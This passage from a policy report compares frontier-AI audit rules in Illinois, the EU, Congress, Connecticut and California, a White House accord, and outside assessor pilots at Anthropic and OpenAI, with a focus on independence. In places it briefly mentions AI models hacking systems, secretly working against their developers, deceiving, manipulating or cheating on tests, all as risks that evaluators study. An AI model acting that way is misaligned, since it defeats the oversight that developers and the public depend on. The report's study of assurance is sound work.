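The American laws and bills on frontier AI described here all leave the choice of assessor to the developer, as does the EU's code of practice.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the assessor | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | The developer | The public gets a summary |
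| EU code of practice | In use, but signing is voluntary | The developer | The EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the U.S. House | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Federal overseers |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law | The company, from up to five approved IVOs | Courts, if the company relies on its certificate |
| California SB 813 | Failed | The developer, from accredited bodies | Courts, if the developer claimed protection |

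#### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must commission a compliance audit from an independent third party every year and publish a high-level summary, according to MINT. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers, endorsed the bill.

Because the duty is to "commission" the audit, the developer can choose its auditor and replace one that proves strict. The published summary offers some protection because it shows the public that an audit took place, but it may leave out important findings.

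A compliance audit is also narrower than a safety assessment. The auditor checks only whether the company did what the law requires, so a developer could pass and still release a model with a danger that lawmakers didn't foresee.

The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of an audit, but it is based on sales rather than risk. A well-funded start-up with few sales could build one of the world's most capable models without having to be audited. The delay until 2028 gives auditors about 18 months from the signing to hire staff and agree on methods, but developers will release several more generations of models before the first compulsory audit.

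#### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Most leading Western developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

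Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for these risks, in addition to testing the models themselves. MINT notes that the evaluators must get adequate access, information and time. The developer picks the evaluators and has to explain the choice to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the Act. The developer also gives the Office the evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office supervises developers but doesn't license evaluators.

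The code allows a developer to do without outside evaluators in two situations:

- The new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already been through the code's process.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any.

Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Without the exception for similar models, a developer would have to bring in outside evaluators for every minor update. But the developer is the first to judge whether the models are similar enough, and an outside evaluator might have caught an error in that judgement.

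The exception for failed searches reflects how few evaluators exist, but it could also reward a developer for offering poor terms. If a company proposes two weeks of testing and a veto over publication, good evaluators may refuse, and the company can then report that it found nobody. The code discourages this by requiring the developer to justify the lack of an outside evaluator to the AI Office and to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

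The code is more generous to evaluators who study a model after its release. Besides giving them the free access mentioned earlier, it rules out legal retaliation against those who test in good faith and follow its disclosure conditions. This protection reduces the intimidation threat more directly than anything in the New York or Illinois laws, but it helps least with models that a company uses only internally.

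#### Bills and pilots that rely on licensed verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license AI auditors, but developers would still choose which one to hire. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House in July 2026 as the successor to a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to AI Frontiers, the largest frontier developers would have to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Reporting to the government makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad audit.

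Connecticut has gone further with this model than any other state. Its AI law, passed in spring 2026, sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department can approve IVOs. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't make it immune. A judge could still hear evidence that the IVO had been careless, so the company has a reason to care about the audit's quality as well as its result.

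California's SB 813 would have offered developers a bigger reward, a shield from tort liability (claims for damages by people they had harmed), if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. Fathom backed the bill, which failed in the 2026 session. AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

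A certificate's legal effect influences how hard a company will look for a lenient verifier. If the certificate only helps the company in court, an easy one from a little-known verifier may be worth less than a strict one that a judge would respect. If it blocks lawsuits altogether, a certificate from the most lenient approved body is worth as much as any other.

### The White House accord

In the accord of 29 September 2026, six companies made promises about audits without any law requiring them to. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it with President Trump, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The two-page document describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

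1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They should also keep models from hacking into systems or getting access in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

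The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The board committee is the accord's most promising safeguard for auditors. Under Sarbanes–Oxley, a similar committee hires and pays the financial auditor. The accord has the committee read the auditor's reports, but the published summaries don't include a power to appoint the auditor. If the executives who want to launch a model also pick its auditor, the report may already be too lenient when it reaches the committee.

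Under the accord, the reports also do not go to the government or the public. An auditor that disagreed with the company could take the matter to the board committee, but the accord provides no way to escalate it further.

#### "Independent" without a definition

Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, pointed out in November that the accord defines neither independence nor conflicts of interest. She adds that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments that differ greatly in rigour and objectivity. She wants companies to set minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts and have someone independent review the audits' quality.

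Her firm would probably meet any qualifications modelled on existing accreditation, while a research group like METR might have to change how it works to meet them. That is a reason to be careful about who writes the qualifications. But legislators can define independence, as they did in both laws with completed audits, and New York's definition is one paragraph long.

#### The December deadlines

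The accord set no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December after officials met the six companies. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, each company will form its internal team and announce how it plans to introduce technical controls.

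The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor might then help write them, which would create a self-review threat when it later judges whether they work. The company could avoid this by having its internal team write the standards and letting the auditor comment only on whether they are clear enough to test.

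The statement's word "monitor" could also cause confusion. Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. A firm that monitors models day to day is running one of those controls, so someone else should do the audit.

#### The assessors named so far

Two of the six companies had named outside assessors before the December meeting. Anthropic cited the accord on 15 October when it announced that METR had started work with "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest investors, also invested in Hugging Face in 2023. A good definition of independence would require the two companies to disclose this tie, even though it doesn't give Anthropic control over Hugging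 Face.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the accord.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward |
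| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by analysing models' internal workings |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

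Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows what one company accepts as an independent assessment when no law defines one. Starting in early December, Transluce gets six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no fee, while OpenAI pays for computing and supplies the equipment and workspace.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Screening can protect a company's secrets, but it also gives the company a say in who assesses it. A company could cite a vague security concern to keep out a known critic. This would be harder if the company published how many people it rejected, with a general reason for each.

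Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, much as described in the accord. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. Transluce will publish which requests for more access OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

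Apollo has a larger team, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. The restriction prevents an evaluator from publishing office rumours, but an employee's warning may be most valuable when the company would rather not confirm it.

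Goodfire's role fits the accord's description of an external auditor least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though it may hope for another offer.

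If the older laws' definitions applied, OpenAI probably could not use Goodfire to audit the same models. New York disqualifies anyone who was involved in developing the tool, and helping to debug a model's training comes close to that. The DSA would make Goodfire wait 12 months after selling related services before auditing. The accord has no such rule, so OpenAI can decide whether a firm that helps fix its models counts as the independent auditor it promised to hire.
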